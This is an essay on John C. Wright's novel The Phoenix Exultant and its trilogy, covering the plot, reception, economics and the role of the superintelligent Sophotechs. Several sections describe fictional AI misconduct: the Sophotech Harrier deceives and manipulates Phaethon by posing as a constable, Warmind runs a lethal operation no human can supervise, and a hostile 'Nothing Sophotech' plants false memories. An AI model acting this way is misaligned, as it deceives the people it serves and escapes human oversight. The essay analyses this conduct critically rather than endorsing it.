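# John C. Wright's The Phoenix Exultant and the Sophotechs of the Golden Oecumene

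## The novel, the trilogy and its world

*The Phoenix Exultant* is a science fiction novel by the American writer John C. Wright, the second volume of his Golden Age trilogy. Tor Books published it in May 2003, on the 1st according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Phoenix Exultant* and on the 16th according to Tor Publishing Group's *The Phoenix Exultant*. It follows *The Golden Age* (2002), Wright's first published novel, and leads straight into *The Golden Transcendence*. Monsen (2005), in *The Golden Age*, a review of all three books, dates the last volume to 2003, while the SF Encyclopedia's *Wright, John C* dates it to 2004. The trilogy is set in the remote future in the Golden Oecumene (from the Greek for the inhabited world), a civilization in a solar system so rich that hardly anyone has to work or die. The Sophotechs, machines far more intelligent than any human, advise its citizens but refuse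 to rule them. The hero, Phaethon, is an engineer who wants to leave for the stars.

The three volumes are one large novel that Tor split, according to Olson's review of *The Phoenix Exultant* for the New England Science Fiction Association. Olson adds that the novel has no good stopping place near the middle, so three parts suited it better than two. A reader who starts with the second volume therefore begins in the middle of the action, with the hero already in exile.

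### How the premise arose

Wright trained as a lawyer but never practised, and worked as a journalist and then a technical writer. He told West in *An Interview with John C. Wright*, for the review site MostlyFiction, that the story began with an image of a golden ship hanging in the heavens. He first meant to use it in a role-playing game in which the players would acquire the only starship ever made and have the whole universe to explore, with nobody from Earth to help them.

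Wright had to explain what sort of society could build a starship, yet would build only one and leave it in private hands. His answer was a very wealthy free-market society, more devoted to liberty than present-day America, where he thought the federal government would seize such a ship. He also needed a way for people to reach the stars without travelling faster than light, so he lengthened human life and then let people return from death as restored copies of their own minds.

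The two answers together explain why there is only one ship. If the machinery of immortality works only near home, anyone who sails beyond its range risks real death. Immortals grow more cautious with every century, so only a man "reckless by the standards of the timid immortals" would go.

Much of the rest followed. A society that put up with such a man had to be very tolerant, "an Ayn Rand utopia" in Wright's phrase, after the novelist who championed laissez-faire capitalism. But nobody could stand to tolerate unpleasant neighbours without limit, so Wright gave people filters to shut out what they dislike, and a private college of eminent citizens, the Hortators, to enforce decent conduct by boycott. People who can edit memories cannot be sure who they are, which suggested a hero with amnesia. Superhuman machines would see through every deception at once, leaving the story without a plot,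 so he set it during a masquerade, while the machines were busy preparing for something greater.

The writing was less orderly than this. Wright told West that he was guessing at the reasoning of his muse, had no outline, and did not know who the old man in the first chapter was until the character gave his name. Even so, several of the trilogy's institutions are there because the plot needed them, which is a reason for caution in reading it as a forecast.

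### The story

*The Golden Age* opens during a year of festivities. An old man accuses Phaethon of being an impostor, and a visitor from Neptune tells him that part of his memory is missing. He eventually learns that he had spent an immense fortune on a starship a hundred kilometres long, the Phoenix Exultant, and that the Hortators feared colonies at other stars would one day lead to war. His wife Daphne, sure that he would die in space, shut herself inside a computer-generated dream with no way out. He broke into the crypt where her body lay, and a soldier, Atkins, threw him to the ground. The Hortators then agreed not to exile him if he forgot the ship, and nearly everyone else forgot it too. Recovering his memories breaks the agreement, and they cast him out.

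The second volume begins with Phaethon alone on Earth in a suit of golden armour. Nobody may sell him anything or give him food, and he dares not use the public network because he believes an enemy virus is waiting for him there. An airship takes him to Talaimannar, on Ceylon, where outcasts go. The permanent exiles, the Afloats, live in the bay on derelict houses they have dragged out to sea. Their employer, Ironjoy, controls their only source of work and drugs. On his first night Phaethon gets drunk, signs away his armour and hands out its lining, which his new friends take as a drug. He bluffs Ironjoy into returning what remains, and the Afloats throw him into the sea, where he nearly drowns. To stay sane he has to erase many of his brain's enhancements. A nightmare convinces him that his enemy comes from the Silent Oecumene, a lost human colony at the black hole Cygnus X-1.

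He then has Ironjoy arrested, takes over the business, and tries to turn the Afloats into sober workers. He plans to raise enough money to contact the Neptunians, who now own his ship, and get them to hire him as its pilot. The Hortators win over his backers and burn the abandoned houses that he was salvaging for parts. His workers riot, and the constables take them away. A living copy of Daphne then gives up her place in society to join him. He resists her at first because she is not his wife, but, as Olson tells it, he comes to see that she is closer to the woman he loved than the original now is. With her help and Atkins's, he learns how his enemies tricked him into exile. He gets aboard the Phoenix Exultant, and the book ends as the ship prepares to go after them.

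In *The Golden Transcendence* Phaethon confronts the Nothing Sophotech, the artificial mind behind the attacks on him.

### Recorded minds and filtered senses

Practical immortality depends on noetics, the science of recording minds. In the appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy*, Wright explains that Sophotech mathematics made it possible to copy a mind so finely that neither instruments nor the person's own family could tell the copy from the original. The law treats any copy with enough continuity of memory as the same person. Nearly everyone in the Oecumene accepts this convention as immortality, though Wright allows that philosophers and Sophotechs might still hold that "the dead, despite all appearances, truly were dead".

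The plot repeatedly depends on the convention. Phaethon's "father" Helion, who made him from a template of his own mind, died in a solar storm while trying to protect the ship. The Helion who replaced him lacks the dead man's last memories, and his formal name marks him as a "Relic". The Daphne who follows Phaethon into exile is "Tercius", a later copy. Phaethon was "Prime", the original, until he lost his stored copies and became, as another character tells him, "Phaethon Zero of Nothing".

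People who can record a mind can also edit it, and this puts Phaethon in an absurd position. He remembers an attack by an alien mind, but when an examination shows that the memory is false, he concludes that somebody tampered with the examination. The owner of the airship, a very old war cyborg, repeats this reasoning back to him step by step, then says he only wanted to be sure of the circumstances. Later, a free diagnostic program reports that Phaethon's dread of the network is out of character. He decides that the program's makers are biased and switches it off.

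Citizens use this network, the Mentality, to talk, remember, look things up and trade, often in a currency of computer time counted in seconds. A sense-filter edits what its owner sees and hears. Wright introduces both by showing Phaethon without them. In the opening scene he walks into a crowd in which more than three quarters of the figures are grey, faceless mannequins, stand-ins for people who are somewhere else. A filter would have given them faces and costumes. He cannot read the signs or understand the answer when he asks a woman for directions, and everyone else's filter leaves him out of what they see and hear.

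Wright told West that the filter is a metaphor for the ordinary wish to see what one wants to see. He soon shows that wish failing, when a crowd gathers to hear the Deep Ones, whale-like beings who sing in the open air once every thousand years. Phaethon makes himself known, and the people in the crowd use their filters to blot him out. But the Deep Ones have no filters and will not sing for a listener who cannot pay, so the crowd stands in silence until the airship takes Phaethon away.

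### Seven ages and four kinds of brain

The historians of the Oecumene divide the past into seven "mental structures", each a change in how human beings think. Wright sets them out in the appendices:

1. Language and abstract ideas separate human from animal consciousness.
2. Writing brings the calendar, law, literature, money and organized war.
3. People turn reason on the sources of reason itself. This age includes modern science, industry, capitalism and the first moon landing.
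4. Electronic links to the nervous system join people into mass-minds, or Compositions, which bring universal peace, suppress the individual and stagnate.
5. Biologists grow new kinds of brain. The new kinds cannot understand one another, and they go to war. Individual minds return, and a ship leaves for Cygnus X-1.
6. The first wholly artificial minds, the Sophotechs, appear. Lawmakers have prepared for them, and the change is peaceful.
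7. Noetics makes human minds recordable, and the age of immortality begins.

The four kinds of human brain, or neuroforms, differ in how their parts connect. The basic form keeps the traditional hierarchy of hindbrain, midbrain and cortex. Warlocks have the cortex wired to the midbrain, which gives them reliable intuition and controlled states of dreaming. Cerebellines have the cortex wired to the hindbrain and take in many points of view at once. Invariants have every part connected to every other and think without passion. Wright called the Invariants a homage to the rational supermen in A. E. van Vogt's fiction. Some beings combine several kinds of mind. Old-Woman-of-the-Sea, who saves Phaethon from drowning, is both a Cerebelline and a mass-mind whose thoughts run through kelp, fish and tides.

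These differences affect politics. The cyborg once bombed Warlocks on behalf of a mass-mind that demanded a single exact law for all. The Warlocks, who recognize only poetic justice, won and put explosives in the heads of the surviving bombardiers. They let random radio pulses set off the explosives, so that the men would feel the same uncertainty as the people they had bombed.

The cyborg also makes the best case for Phaethon's ship, though an uncomfortable one. It argues that the violent fifth age was better than the static fourth because genius and invention ruled it, and that the seventh age is static again. It agrees with the Hortators that colonies would bring war among the stars, but thinks a million new civilizations would be worth the horror. Phaethon, who believes that men are not so irrational, does not know whether to take this as praise.

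### A small state, but a state

Wright's appendices give the Golden Oecumene a government, although summaries of the trilogy often call it an anarchist society. It has a Parliament for humans, a Meeting of the Minds for independent machines, a court called the Curia, and volunteer constables. Parliament mainly debates intellectual property and taxes. Wright describes the taxes as "Atkins' salary", referring to the soldier who makes up the entire armed forces. Monsen, writing in *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, describes Atkins as a super-soldier with a weapon in every cell, and judges the government limited "but firmly in place".

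The government has no power to help people in difficulty, so nobody turns to it or struggles to control it. Elections are rare because citizens can have minds made to represent them. The Hortators hold the main social power. Within its narrow limits, though, the law is severe. The Curia sentences Ironjoy to six seconds of direct pain and two hours of artificial remorse, after which he must live through his victims' experiences. The courts also enforce contracts people signed while voluntarily drunk, which is how Phaethon nearly loses his armour.

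The label does have a source in the novel, where Wright uses the words "peaceful anarchy" to describe the colony at Cygnus X-1, whose example inspired the Golden Oecumene to make government by force *almost* unnecessary. He is also not entirely consistent about how far the state's authority extends. In the appendices, Talaimannar lies outside the Commonwealth's political authority, but in the novel constables swarm over the town and the Curia tries its leading citizen.

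### Reception

Kirkus Reviews gave the second volume a starred review, praised its wit and inventiveness, and found Wright's creation steadily more addictive. Olson recommended it very highly and thought it handled Phaethon's struggle over the copied Daphne particularly well. His closest comparison, which he found unsatisfactory, was Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* as Jack Vance might have written it.

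Monsen was less enthusiastic. He admired the trilogy's imagination, but thought the first volume the strongest, the second slightly dimmer and more contemplative, and the third confusing. He found too much of the dialogue to be "endless discourses of doubt, like John Galt channeling Hamlet" (Galt is the speechmaking hero of Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*). He also complained that this far future looks much like twentieth-century computer culture, down to Neptunians who send one another Trojan horse viruses as pranks. His objections were to the storytelling, and he did not object to the politics.

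Terry Lago wrote the harshest review, Fantasy Literature's *The Phoenix Exultant*. Lago had enjoyed the first book but found the second's dialogue far too colloquial, its motives over-explained, and Daphne's change from victim to hero inexplicable. The complaint about dialogue is only partly fair. The Afloats speak a broad pidgin, but Phaethon speaks so stiffly that they make fun of him, and the complaint fits Daphne and Atkins better. Olson notes that the Sophotechs made sure the copy of Daphne lacked the flaw that drove the original into her dream. That explains why the two women differ, but hardly why the copy changes so much between volumes.

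Lago also felt that not much happens. Tor describes a quest across the transformed solar system, but the spaceflight comes late. In the text on Wright's website, "Farewell to Talaimannar" is the thirty-fifth of thirty-nine parts.

The SF Encyclopedia ranks the trilogy as Wright's most successful completed work, but finds his handling of women uneasy in general and teases Phaethon for opposing people who think "differently, and therefore wrongly". It also rejects the label of hard science fiction, the kind that keeps closely to known science. Wright told West that he wanted to imagine nothing that modern science has shown to be impossible, but he calls his own genre space opera, which he says is more about motion and adventure than scientific realism.

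## Machines that advise but do not rule

Sophotechs do most of the thinking in the Golden Oecumene. They run houses, plead in court, investigate crimes and host the millennial celebrations, but they hold no civil office. The cast list in the appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy* gives each one a capacity, in a unit called a cycle that Wright does not define:

| Mind | Role | Capacity (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
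| Ayesha | cottage-mind used by Daphne | 10,000 |
| Harrier, Monomachos | detective, barrister | 100,000 each |
| Rhadamanthus, Eveningstar | manor-houses | 1 million each |
| Nebuchadnezzar | adviser to the Hortators | 10 million |
| The Ennead | nine groups, including Warmind | over 1 billion each |
| Aurelian | host of the celebrations | 50 billion |
| Earthmind | shared consciousness of the machines on and near Earth | 1 trillion |

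Only the ratios between the minds' capacities are meaningful. Earthmind has a million times the capacity of the mind that runs Phaethon's family home, but even the smaller Sophotechs are far beyond human beings. In the second volume, Harrier, near the bottom of the list, spends half a second checking every citizen's records for odd behaviour. Harrier counts that as 789 billion seconds of computer time, or about 25,000 years.

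The first Sophotechs surprised everyone by all turning down political power, even the vote. They avoid conflict among themselves by altering their own priorities, a kind of politics too fast for people to follow. Their Meeting of the Minds is separate from the human Parliament.

These bodies have little to do, largely because people can predict what they would decide. If two neighbours quarrel over a patent, a simulation can show how the Curia, the high court, would rule. A trial would only add expense for the one who would lose, so the two settle on the terms the court would have imposed. Parliament works in a similar way. Insurers, banks, reporters and policy analysts, known together as the Shadow Administers, forecast what constituents want and warn any member who is about to offend them. If people doubt that the forecasts are honest or competent, they can hold a special election.

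### Power without office

Humans keep the final authority under this arrangement, but they seldom use it. Someone who cannot check a forecast has to trust the forecaster, who then does most of the judging. Special elections give Parliament's voters some protection, but Wright describes no similar check on predictions about the Curia. His cast list puts the court's justices under "Simulacra, Fictional Persons, Constructs".

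The machines also influence what people see. In the opening of *The Golden Age*, machine intelligences run the sense-filters and smooth over every inconsistency in an edited scene, thinking a million or a billion times faster than the person looking at it. Earthmind has absorbed older artificial minds that once served as police and administrative authorities. The Sophotechs do all of the Oecumene's intellectual labour, in an economy that uses computer time as money, but Wright does not say in his appendices how much of its wealth they own.

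Old-Woman-of-the-Sea, the ocean mind, tells Phaethon that Earthmind rules the land, and complains that its machines block her growth by strictly legal means. But she also says that Earthmind wants to help him and that its own rules prevent it. This makes Earthmind sound more like a very powerful citizen than a sovereign. Monsen gave the machines a larger role, writing that the trilogy's AIs "act as governors".

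Warmind is a plain exception to the rule against office. Phaethon believes that no Sophotech may serve in the government, the military or the constabulary, yet Warmind belongs to the armed forces and threatens him with trial for treason, the only crime that carries the death penalty. A human does remain in command. Warmind calls the soldier Atkins "sir", and obeys when he orders it to keep the incident from the courts. But the operation that Phaethon tried to stop involves shooting an innocent man in Alaska through the head, because an enemy agent is hiding in his mind, and following the agent's thoughts for four hundredths of a second. Atkins can authorize such an action but cannot supervise it. (The man recovers from a stored copy and knows nothing about it.)

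Harrier's conduct is harder to classify. In Talaimannar he disguises himself as a constable named Pursuivant and urges Phaethon to log on to the network and help prosecute the people who took his armour. Phaethon later objects that impersonating a police officer is a crime. Harrier replies that Pursuivant is a fictional character in the public domain, that it was masquerade season, and that the hand he held out was empty, so no reasonable person would have taken it for a badge. A court might accept this, but Harrier had introduced himself as an officer and said the badge was there, and Phaethon could not check because he dared not use the network.

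Harrier wanted Phaethon to recover the armour because Phaethon could not pilot his ship without it. Phaethon suspected at the time that a Sophotech was using the constables to manipulate him, but he thought it was Nebuchadnezzar, the Hortators' adviser.

All of this gives Sophotechs a great deal of control over what happens, which most people would call power, even though it gives them no right to command civilians.

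### Exile by boycott

The Hortators forbid anyone to give Phaethon food, drink, shelter, comfort or charity, or to trade with him. Kirkus Reviews reported that anyone who speaks with him must share his exile, but the novel's ban does not, in theory, cover speech.

Sophotechs help enforce the ban. If Phaethon tries to buy something at the celebrations, Aurelian has to warn the seller. If he asks for nothing, he expects Aurelian to stay silent, since Sophotechs by long tradition do not volunteer information. So when a juggler tries to hand him a glass of champagne, Phaethon has to jerk his hand away himself. Even Harrier, disguised as the constable, will not open a jammed door for him, because that might count as charity, so Phaethon squeezes through the gap and falls twenty feet into the sea.

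Harrier's only advice to Phaethon was to go to Talaimannar. Phaethon spends many sleepless nights hoping there is some brilliant plan behind it, until the cyborg who flies him there tells him that all outcasts go to Talaimannar. He despairs too soon, because Harrier plans to meet him there. But the cyborg is right that Phaethon has no other choice. Orpheus, who controls the machinery of immortality, pressured the cities to sign the Hortators' accords. Only Talaimannar held out, because Old-Woman-of-the-Sea, who runs it, did not care whether she was mortal. Anyone who dropped Phaethon elsewhere would be helping him trespass. Many contracts also spread the ban by obliging the signer, in the fine print, to join the Hortators' boycotts.

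The Oecumene promises its citizens freedom from force, meaning that nobody may beat, rob or imprison them. This promise doesn't cover private pressure, so other people can still ruin a citizen just by refusing to deal with him, and the Hortators depend on being able to use such pressure.

Wright makes a serious argument for the Hortators. A free government cannot compel its citizens to hold the values that keep it free, so somebody else has to uphold those values by persuasion. For example, according to a fellow exile, Drusillet raised more than a hundred children entirely inside simulations. The law required her to wake them when they were grown and tell them the truth, but it could not stop them from going back, and she had brought them up to be too timid to do anything else. "All legal. All wrong," the other exile says. The Hortators could act against her even though the courts could not.

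Wright told West that libertarian theory accepts boycotts and monopolies if they come from the free market rather than from force or government decree. He admitted that a monopolist would have great power to make one customer conform if the other customers agreed. The cyborg supports Wright's position when Phaethon describes the Peers, the seven magnates who coordinate their businesses, as monopolists. It answers that the law lets anyone compete with them, whereas the authorities in its own day sent their opponents to an "Absorption Chamber".

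Libertarians can object on their own principles. Orpheus holds a patent on his technology, and many libertarians regard patents as monopolies granted by the state. The clauses that oblige people to join boycotts also have little effect unless a court will enforce them, and if a court will, the boycott indirectly relies on force. And if every landowner has signed the accords, a man may have nowhere on land where he is allowed to stand, even though nobody has touched him.

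Other objections do not depend on libertarian premises. The cyborg says that when the Hortators wanted everyone to forget Phaethon's ship, they pressed hardest on the poor, who had no means to resist. At the start of the trilogy, Phaethon argues that simple societies stay simple by crushing anyone who steps out of his role. An old man replies that cosmopolitan societies can be "just as ruthless".

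The boycott has limits. Some exiles serve fixed terms and then get their old lives back, and groups that hate the Hortators still hire exiles in secret. The biggest exception comes from a Sophotech, Aurelian. Near the end of the second volume, he offers to make Phaethon immortal again by storing a copy of his mind on a machine that Daphne says Orpheus did not design. She had warned Aurelian that the Hortators would ostracize him too, and he answered, "Let them try." One adviser can undo the worst part of the sentence whenever he likes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sophotechs only advise.

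### Life under Ironjoy

The Afloats live on the water because nobody charges rent there. Swarms of thumb-sized constables hover over them, and one exile says that without the constables the Afloats would soon club each other to death. Ironjoy controls the Afloats much as the Hortators control everyone else, by threatening not to deal with them. If Phaethon causes any more trouble, Ironjoy will refuse to rent to him or sell him food at any price.

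Phaethon is already in debt. After one night he owes more than 200 units in rent for his house's revived computer mind, and a boat ride home would add 25. Ironjoy has also been charging him a consultation fee since he started speaking. The job on offer pays four chits an hour for lending out his brain as spare storage. If a chit is the same as a unit, the 200 alone would take him fifty hours to pay off. Ironjoy's shop stocks personalities that cannot feel fatigue or boredom for use during working hours, and false memories and drugs for the rest of the day, but nothing that would make a worker more intelligent.

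Oecumene law makes the exiles' situation worse because it enforces any bargain, however foolish. Ordinary citizens can live with such a strict law because a Sophotech will warn them when they are about to sign something stupid. The exiles live under the same law without that adviser, and they have no habit of mistrust to protect them. Much of the apparent success of free contract in the Oecumene is therefore due to good advice.

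The novel also shows weak people using private pressure successfully. After the Curia has punished Ironjoy, Drusillet offers to bring back a little over half of the Afloats, but only if he keeps the rules Phaethon introduced while running the business, including job training and sobriety tests. In effect, she has organized a strike. But the bargain was possible only because the state had acted first, as Ironjoy has lost his talent for bullying and blames the Curia for the loss.

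### Why humans still have work

Ironjoy can find jobs for people even in a world full of Sophotechs. Drusillet explains that the machines cannot do everything at once, so people can still do some things more cheaply, even if they are slower and stupider. In her last job she edited a man's memories for his autobiography and cut the parts that made poor theatre.

This is comparative advantage, which Wright's appendices call the Law of Association, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises's name for it. Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian lawyer, praised the trilogy's economics, which he thought close to the Austrian school. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates the principle with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at every task. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because an hour of the master's time is worth more at the loom.

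Suppose that in an hour a Sophotech can make 1,000 designs or 100 songs, and a human can make 1 design or half a song. The Sophotech is far better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each song it writes, while the human gives up only 2. Both gain if the human writes songs, the Sophotech makes designs, and they trade at any rate between 2 and 10 designs per song.

Say one song trades for 6 designs. The human can then earn 3 designs from an hour of songwriting, instead of the 1 they could make in an hour of designing. The Sophotech can spend an hour making designs, trade 600 of them for 100 songs and keep 400. If it had spent that hour writing the songs itself, it would have no designs.

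The law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that the human can live on 3 designs an hour. If food and a room cost the equivalent of 4, he goes hungry even while making the best trade available. The Sophotech will also never pay him more than 5 designs for his half a song, because it could write the same half a song in 18 seconds, the time it needs to make 5 designs. If Sophotechs became ten times faster at both tasks, this limit would stay the same, and his share of everything produced would shrink. The machines might also find better uses for the land and energy he needs to stay alive.

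Economists disagree about how much this matters. Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, holds that in the most straightforward models wages rise once machines can do everything people can. Human bodies work as well as they ever did, and people keep some comparative advantage unless the machines are better at everything in the same proportion. (If the Sophotech could write 500 songs an hour, a song would cost both sides 2 designs and they would have no reason to trade.)

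But Trammell's subject is the labour share, the part of all income that people earn by working, which can fall even while wages rise. He suggests that people may come to want human-made things less, because they could spend the time on far better things. This is awkward for Wright, whose citizens make much of their living by amusing one another. A listener who chooses a human's song gives up time he could have spent listening to a Sophotech's.

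*Robots Are Us*, an older paper, simulates an economy to explore whether smart machines might leave people too poor to buy what the machines make. One group of workers has a comparative advantage in analysis and the other in dealing with people. Some of the possible outcomes are still "quite unpleasant", so choosing work by comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will live well.

Wright's own answer depends more on capital than on the Law of Association. In the appendices, robots do the menial labour and Sophotechs the intellectual labour, which leaves people to be entrepreneurs. Someone thinks of something that might please or help others and rents machines to produce it. There are billions of possible customers, so an idea that appeals to a tiny fraction of them will more than cover the rent. What Wright calls wages are mostly the rental price of machines. This could work well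 for people who have some money and can reach the market, but the Afloats, who get four chits an hour, have almost no money and can sell only to those who will defy the Hortators.

### Sysops, Friendly AI and the Culture

Some early readers of the trilogy were on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would bring longer lives, greater intelligence and more freedom. They discussed the first volume before the second came out.

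The science fiction writer Damien Broderick (2002) described Earthmind as "a kind of Sysop" made up of the nine greatest Sophotechs. A sysop, or system operator, originally ran a computer system and decided what its users could do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had borrowed the word for a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for the physical world and block any act that harmed people against their will.

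Earthmind may be powerful enough to act as a Sysop, but it does not. A Sysop would have made it impossible for people to attack each other as they do in the second volume. Ironjoy seizes Phaethon by the neck, and Phaethon throws him to the deck. Later the Afloats push Phaethon into the sea while the constables look on.

Hal Finney (2003), a programmer and cryptographer, read the book as a variant of Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", artificial intelligence designed so that its goals remain good for humanity. He thought superintelligence was the big problem for anyone writing about the future, because readers cannot enjoy a story in which everyone is superhuman. The writer needs recognizable people and a reason they still exist, and one possible reason is that the machines protect humanity but mostly confine themselves to advice.

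Finney called the Sophotechs' role "relatively passive", yet in his outline of the Oecumene's history he wrote that they "imposed their benevolent rule on humans, forbidding violence". According to the appendices, however, people adopted the principle of never starting a fight before there were any Sophotechs. They did so in the middle of the fifth age, and the machines refused to rule when they arrived. Finney's mistake is understandable, because he was working out the history from hints in the first volume. He did see the harm this refusal allows. Nobody may use anything stronger than words to stop a person from altering his own mind disastrously, and several good characters destroy themselves that way.

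He also compared the Oecumene with the Culture, the interstellar civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, where people also live alongside superintelligent machines. He called the Culture a socialist or communist utopia and the Oecumene a libertarian one. He found both decadent by present standards and full of discontent.

The Culture would treat Phaethon very differently from the Golden Oecumene. Machines called Minds openly run the ships and habitats where its people live, and nobody needs money. Phaethon would have less claim to be governing himself there, but his neighbours could not starve him by refusing to trade.

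## The Nothing Sophotech and the Silent Oecumene

The Golden Oecumene also has a rival within the trilogy, a human colony whose people chose to live without superhuman machines. It began in the fifth age, when a Warlock named Ao Ormgorgon had a dream and followed it to the black hole Cygnus X-1. In the appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy*, he is "captain-monarch" of the Naglfar, a ship on which generations would live and die. In Norse myth, the Naglfar is made of dead men's nails and sails at the end of the world. He took many thousands of Warlocks and contingents of Invariants and Cerebellines. They travelled 1,000 light years, set up a scientific base and turned it into a self-sufficient civilization.

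They went there partly in the hope of endless energy, and Wright explains in the second volume how they got it. The colonists sent a linked pair of particles grazing past the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. One particle fell in, and the other came away with more energy than the pair had started with. They used some of that energy to make a new pair, kept the rest, and repeated the process. The black hole's mass limited the supply, but they could raise the limit by dropping in asteroids or small planets.

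With so much energy, the colonists could duplicate any object, home or piece of information. They had no common property to quarrel over and hardly any need for courts. Their one law came from public distaste for artificial superintelligence: "Thou shalt not create minds superior to the mind of man."

The Golden Oecumene, which modelled itself on the colony, reached a similar peace by nearly the opposite method. Its people stopped tolerating dishonourable conduct and accepted a lack of privacy. With very few exceptions, its Sophotechs "watched everyone and protected everyone". The colonists had more privacy but no superior mind to warn them if something went wrong.

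### The last broadcasts

The two civilizations kept in touch by radio for several thousand years, until the colony stopped answering at the start of the age of immortality. By the dates in the appendices, that was about 11,000 years before the story, so Monsen's date for the colony's founding, "several centuries in the past", is much too recent.

The silence was strange, because the colonists had energy to waste. On Earth even the richest universities had to pool their capital to send a clear signal that far. Their investors hoped for patents and copyrights on whatever came back, and when nothing did, they stopped funding the signals. People began to call the colony the Silent Oecumene.

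Two last messages eventually arrived. The senders of the first declared that all words are false, but went on to argue that freedom requires insanity, because sanity is submission to reality and freedom is incompatible with submission. As evidence they listed seven expressions: 0/0, ∞/∞, 0 × ∞, 1^∞, 0^0, ∞^0 and ∞ − ∞. They argued that it would be insane to deny that one, zero and infinity exist, yet rational operations on them give irrational results, so reality is irrational.

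These expressions, called "indeterminate forms" in calculus, don't support the conclusion. As x approaches zero, x/x stays at 1 and 2x/x stays at 2, although the top and bottom of both fractions approach zero. The symbol 0/0 has no fixed value because it omits how the two quantities approached zero. That gap in the notation isn't evidence either way about whether reality makes sense.

Scholars in the Golden Oecumene believed that the word they translated as "sanity" also meant moral goodness and intellectual superiority. If so, the senders were addressing the Sophotechs. The senders' closing words, "We refuse to endure a reality which favors you," read more like resentment than logic.

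The other message was a recording, which Phaethon relives in his nightmare at the bottom of the sea. Black nanomachinery floods a city in space. Some citizens throw themselves into it, and others are pushed. A band of Invariants fights until defeat is mathematically certain, and then they kill one another. The nanomachinery joins the victims' brains into a single mass, uses their knowledge of their families to trap those still free, and finally beams their minds into the black hole. The man who made the recording becomes infected too, and ends by rejoicing that his warning will carry the infection to the people he had meant to save.

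Nobody on Earth knew who he was, or whether the recording was fiction. The Sophotechs sent probes that lacked the fuel to stop at the colony but, as they passed, found deserted cities coated with blood and black ash. This confirmed the destruction but did not explain it. According to Kirkus Reviews (2003), the colonists in the third volume had apparently moved into the black hole. Kirkus calls the founders rebels, though Wright's appendices describe a scientific expedition. His cast list includes a surviving "Lord of the Silence", Ao Varmatyr.

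### How the enemy trapped Phaethon

The name "Nothing Sophotech" comes from Scaramouche, one of the enemy's agents. The Silent Oecumene was a colony that had banned superhuman minds, but the soldier Atkins finds signs that it had a Sophotech. A Neptunian who visits Phaethon at the start of the trilogy leaves spores and nanomachines in the grass, and Atkins recognizes a Sophotech's work in the way they store data.

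Atkins had been suspicious since the solar storm that killed Helion. He had seen a work of art that analysed the flares, and their movements reminded him of a barrage from his own weapons. Parliament reluctantly paid for a statistical study, which convinced him that somebody had aimed the storm at Phaethon's ship.

The enemy stopped trying to destroy the ship when they saw a chance to own it. Phaethon's lawyer had tricked Gannis, a creditor who would have dismantled the ship, into cancelling a debt. Xenophon, a Neptunian under the enemy's control, could now buy another debt and take possession of the ship intact. To fly it, the enemy also needed Phaethon's armour and knowledge, so they had to get him away from the Sophotechs who looked after him.

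They did this with a false memory. Outside the courthouse, one of the Cacophiles, a movement of people who make themselves hideous, gave Phaethon a black card that planted the memory of a virus attacking him over the network. The fright made him open his forbidden memories, which led to his exile, and left him too afraid to go back on the network, where a mind-reading would have exposed the trick. The Cacophiles also disgusted him so much that he avoided thinking about them, and so never asked what they had done to him.

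Daphne works most of this out by elimination. Phaethon's house would have detected any tampering before the trial, the court during it, and the hospice afterwards, which leaves only his meeting with the Cacophiles. She is impatient with his objection that a man with an altered brain can't know anything. She tells him to look for outside evidence and reminds him of a rule he learned as an apprentice, that every false system contains at least one inconsistency. Daphne is right about the false memory, but she also wrongly concludes that there are no invaders.

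### The creature on the barge

One of the invaders has travelled with Daphne, hidden inside her horse. When Phaethon finally tries the portable mind-reader she has brought, the creature disables it with a beam of energy, which her ring detects. The creature then bursts out of the horse's skull and, to Phaethon's surprise, asks to negotiate.

The creature's terms are that Phaethon give up his body and let his brain suffer forever, which it says will cure him of selfishness. Phaethon replies, "Your offer is quite tempting, sir," and declines. When he asks the creature who it is, it answers, "No memory of that has been permitted to me."

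Harrier, the detective Sophotech, later calculates that the creature's nihilism was a defence, meant to keep it from being "corrupted" while it was on Earth, and notes that the enemy's other known servants are not nihilists. No argument can persuade a mind that thinks all logic is false, and a mind with no memory of its origin will find it hard to question its orders. If Harrier is right, the creature's beliefs are poor evidence of what the Nothing itself believes.

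Phaethon does try to help the creature. He asks it to surrender and says that the Oecumene's science could restore it to sanity "after a brief redaction", meaning an edit to its mind. The creature takes this as an admission that "truth must be imprinted on captive brains by force". This is the creature's best point, because anyone who wants to cure a mind that cannot respond to reasons may have to change it first, without its informed agreement. Phaethon does not really answer, and only asks why, in that case, the creature wanted to negotiate.

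Phaethon then fires every weapon he has, but the creature walks out of the flames. He switches to an emergency persona, a version of himself without emotions. It instantly works out that the enemy never had the power over the network that he had feared, and that the barrier blocking his signals is also designed to trace them. But it can't judge whether his position is weak or strong, because that requires a value judgement, so it shuts itself down.

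The ordinary Phaethon bluffs, saying he will surrender if the Nothing itself promises to let Daphne go. The demand is believable because everyone knows that people brought up in the manor-houses trust only machines. The creature agrees to signal its master, and Atkins, who has been watching from a cliff across the bay, destroys it and gets a bearing on the signal. Atkins admits that he should have waited longer, since he would have learned more by letting the creature leave with Phaethon's head.

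### The case against the Golden Oecumene

The enemy's case comes from the last broadcast, from the creature on the barge, and from Xenophon, who argues it in the third volume. Its main claims, with the replies, are:

1. Sanity means submitting to reality, so a free mind must reject reason. Phaethon answers that a creature whose life really was irrational and meaningless would have no reason to do anything, including bargain with him.
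2. An act is moral only if the person who does it gains nothing. Phaethon cannot see how endless torture would benefit anybody. He says that violence destroys both sides and that peaceful cooperation benefits both.
3. Minds this different have no common ground, so one must absorb the other. The Sophotechs' answer, in Wright's appendices, is that minds can avoid violence if all of them rank cooperation above conflict.
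4. Love makes people weak, because an enemy can threaten those they love. Daphne tells Phaethon to shoot her before he lets the creature use her against him. Phaethon points out that the creature has orders to take him and his armour intact, so he is the one with something to bargain with.
5. The Sophotechs are evil and want only to control the universe into the farthest future, while the Silent Oecumene offers humanity the freedom to spread through the galaxy. This is Xenophon's argument, as Kirkus Reviews reports it. Phaethon refuses to give him the ship because Xenophon hides what he is doing in a code that Phaethon cannot translate.

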